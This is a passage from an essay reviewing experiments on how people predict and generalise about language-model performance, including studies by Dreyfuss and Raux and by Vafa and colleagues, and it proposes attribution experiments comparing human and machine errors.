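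To see how people learn from results, the researchers asked participants for a prediction on one hard question, showed them the result on a different question, and asked for the prediction again. Participants raised their estimates more after a success if the question they saw answered was hard for humans, and lowered them more after a failure if it was easy. When they were judging ChatGPT, each additional 10 percentage points of human difficulty increased the rise after a success by about 1.6 points and reduced the fall after a failure by about 0.8 points. When they were judging people, the figures were about 2.1 and 1.6 points.

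This reasoning is sensible for people, who rarely slip on easy questions and rarely guess correctly on hard ones. Participants apparently assumed ChatGPT was similar, but its results did not follow how hard the questions were for people.

Treating a machine like a person can make someone too generous or too harsh, depending on which result they see. An enthusiast impressed that ChatGPT passed a business school exam and a sceptic appalled that it can't count the letters in "strawberry" may both be doing this. They could disagree without either having a general bias for or against machines.

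Participants had no way of knowing that human difficulty was useless for predicting ChatGPT's results, and it was reasonable to guess at first that it would help. Dreyfuss and Raux warn that their results come from an older model and do not establish how human difficulty relates to AI performance in general. If a newer model tends to fail on the questions people find hard, the same reasoning will give accurate predictions.

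They then tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a question to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time. People were right on 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones. Of the 59 participants who saw an AI that had a name and presented its answers in a humanlike way, 55% ended up with this policy and 34% used the AI for everything. Of the 58 who saw a neutral "black box", 73% ended up with the best policy and 15% used the AI for everything.

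The samples are small, and the humanlike presentation might have increased trust in other ways. The mistake also had only a small effect on scores. On ten easy and ten hard questions, the best policy would produce an average of 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 for using the AI throughout.

The last experiment involved Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions about parenting. The researchers chose pairs of useless answers to the same question, in which one answer was a more understandable mistake than the other. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would not help, but a person might have misread the question that way. Advice on baby food brands would be equally useless and much stranger.

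Among current or expecting parents, 49% of the 451 who saw the more understandable mistakes chose to receive a link to Dewey rather than to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the 454 who saw the stranger ones. Only 3.3% and 1.3% later used the chatbot, or about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is much better evidence. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so their views of it shouldn't have differed so much. But each participant saw only one kind of mistake, and someone who sees an assistant confuse car seats with baby food may reasonably wonder what else it will misread.

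### Predicting one answer from another

Mathematics questions have a fairly clear order of difficulty, but people use chatbots for tasks that have little in common. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 examples of how people generalise across 79 kinds of task. A participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate.

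For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy should hardly affect anyone's view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when that would happen.

BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. On an ordinary multiple-choice question, a failure should count for more than a success, so this difference need not reflect harshness towards machines. The experiment also included no human answerers, so it can't show whether people would have treated a person differently.

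People's generalisations were sometimes badly wrong. Seeing a model correctly answer a question about household saving made them more confident that it would get a basic arithmetic sum right, but Llama-2 70B got the saving question right and the sum wrong. The same model correctly tracked the positions of players who swapped places in a football match, then failed a nearly identical problem. If a person gave those two answers, we would suspect a careless slip.

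Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models by how well people's expectations matched the models' actual answers. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers counted equally. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, it came last, scoring 0.379 to the 0.392 of Alpaca, a much smaller model. They conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

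The evidence for this conclusion is thin, although it is plausible that a model that gets more right answers gives people more reasons to expect success elsewhere. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions that the model failed. People would therefore have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of success on the questions it failed, and Alpaca 61%. These expectations were also BERT's estimates of what people would think, based on 500 pairs of questions.

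*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate its performance relative to their own.

### What researchers have yet to measure

A limited search found no experiment that asked people to attribute the same success or failure to ability, luck or circumstance, with only the label "human" or "machine" changed. It also found no study that compared AI enthusiasts with sceptics, or that measured whether researchers who evaluate models excuse failures or discount successes unevenly. Such studies may exist, but for now the claim that researchers do this rests on examples and impressions, as does Buckner's charge of anthropofabulation.

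The participants in these experiments were mostly students, online workers and parents. They may differ from specialists, who know more about how models work but may also have a public position to defend. Professionals also misjudge AI. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that high-quality AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight. But deciding how much to rely on a prediction about a patient is a different task from interpreting a model's test score.

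In a simple attribution experiment, participants would see the answer 85 to the sum 36 + 59 and be told that it came from either a schoolchild or a language model. They would estimate how likely it was that the child or model could not add, had slipped or had misread the question. Other participants would see the correct answer, 95, and choose whether to attribute it to skill, luck or having seen the sum before. The experimenters could ask beforehand how capable participants thought language models were, then check whether enthusiasts and sceptics explained the same answer differently.

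Even if the label changed people's explanations, that would not prove bias, because the same wrong answer can be a slip in a child and a lack of competence in a model. The experimenters could tell whether participants who excused the child and blamed the model were being unfair only after giving new sums to children and models that had made this error and measuring how often each got them right.
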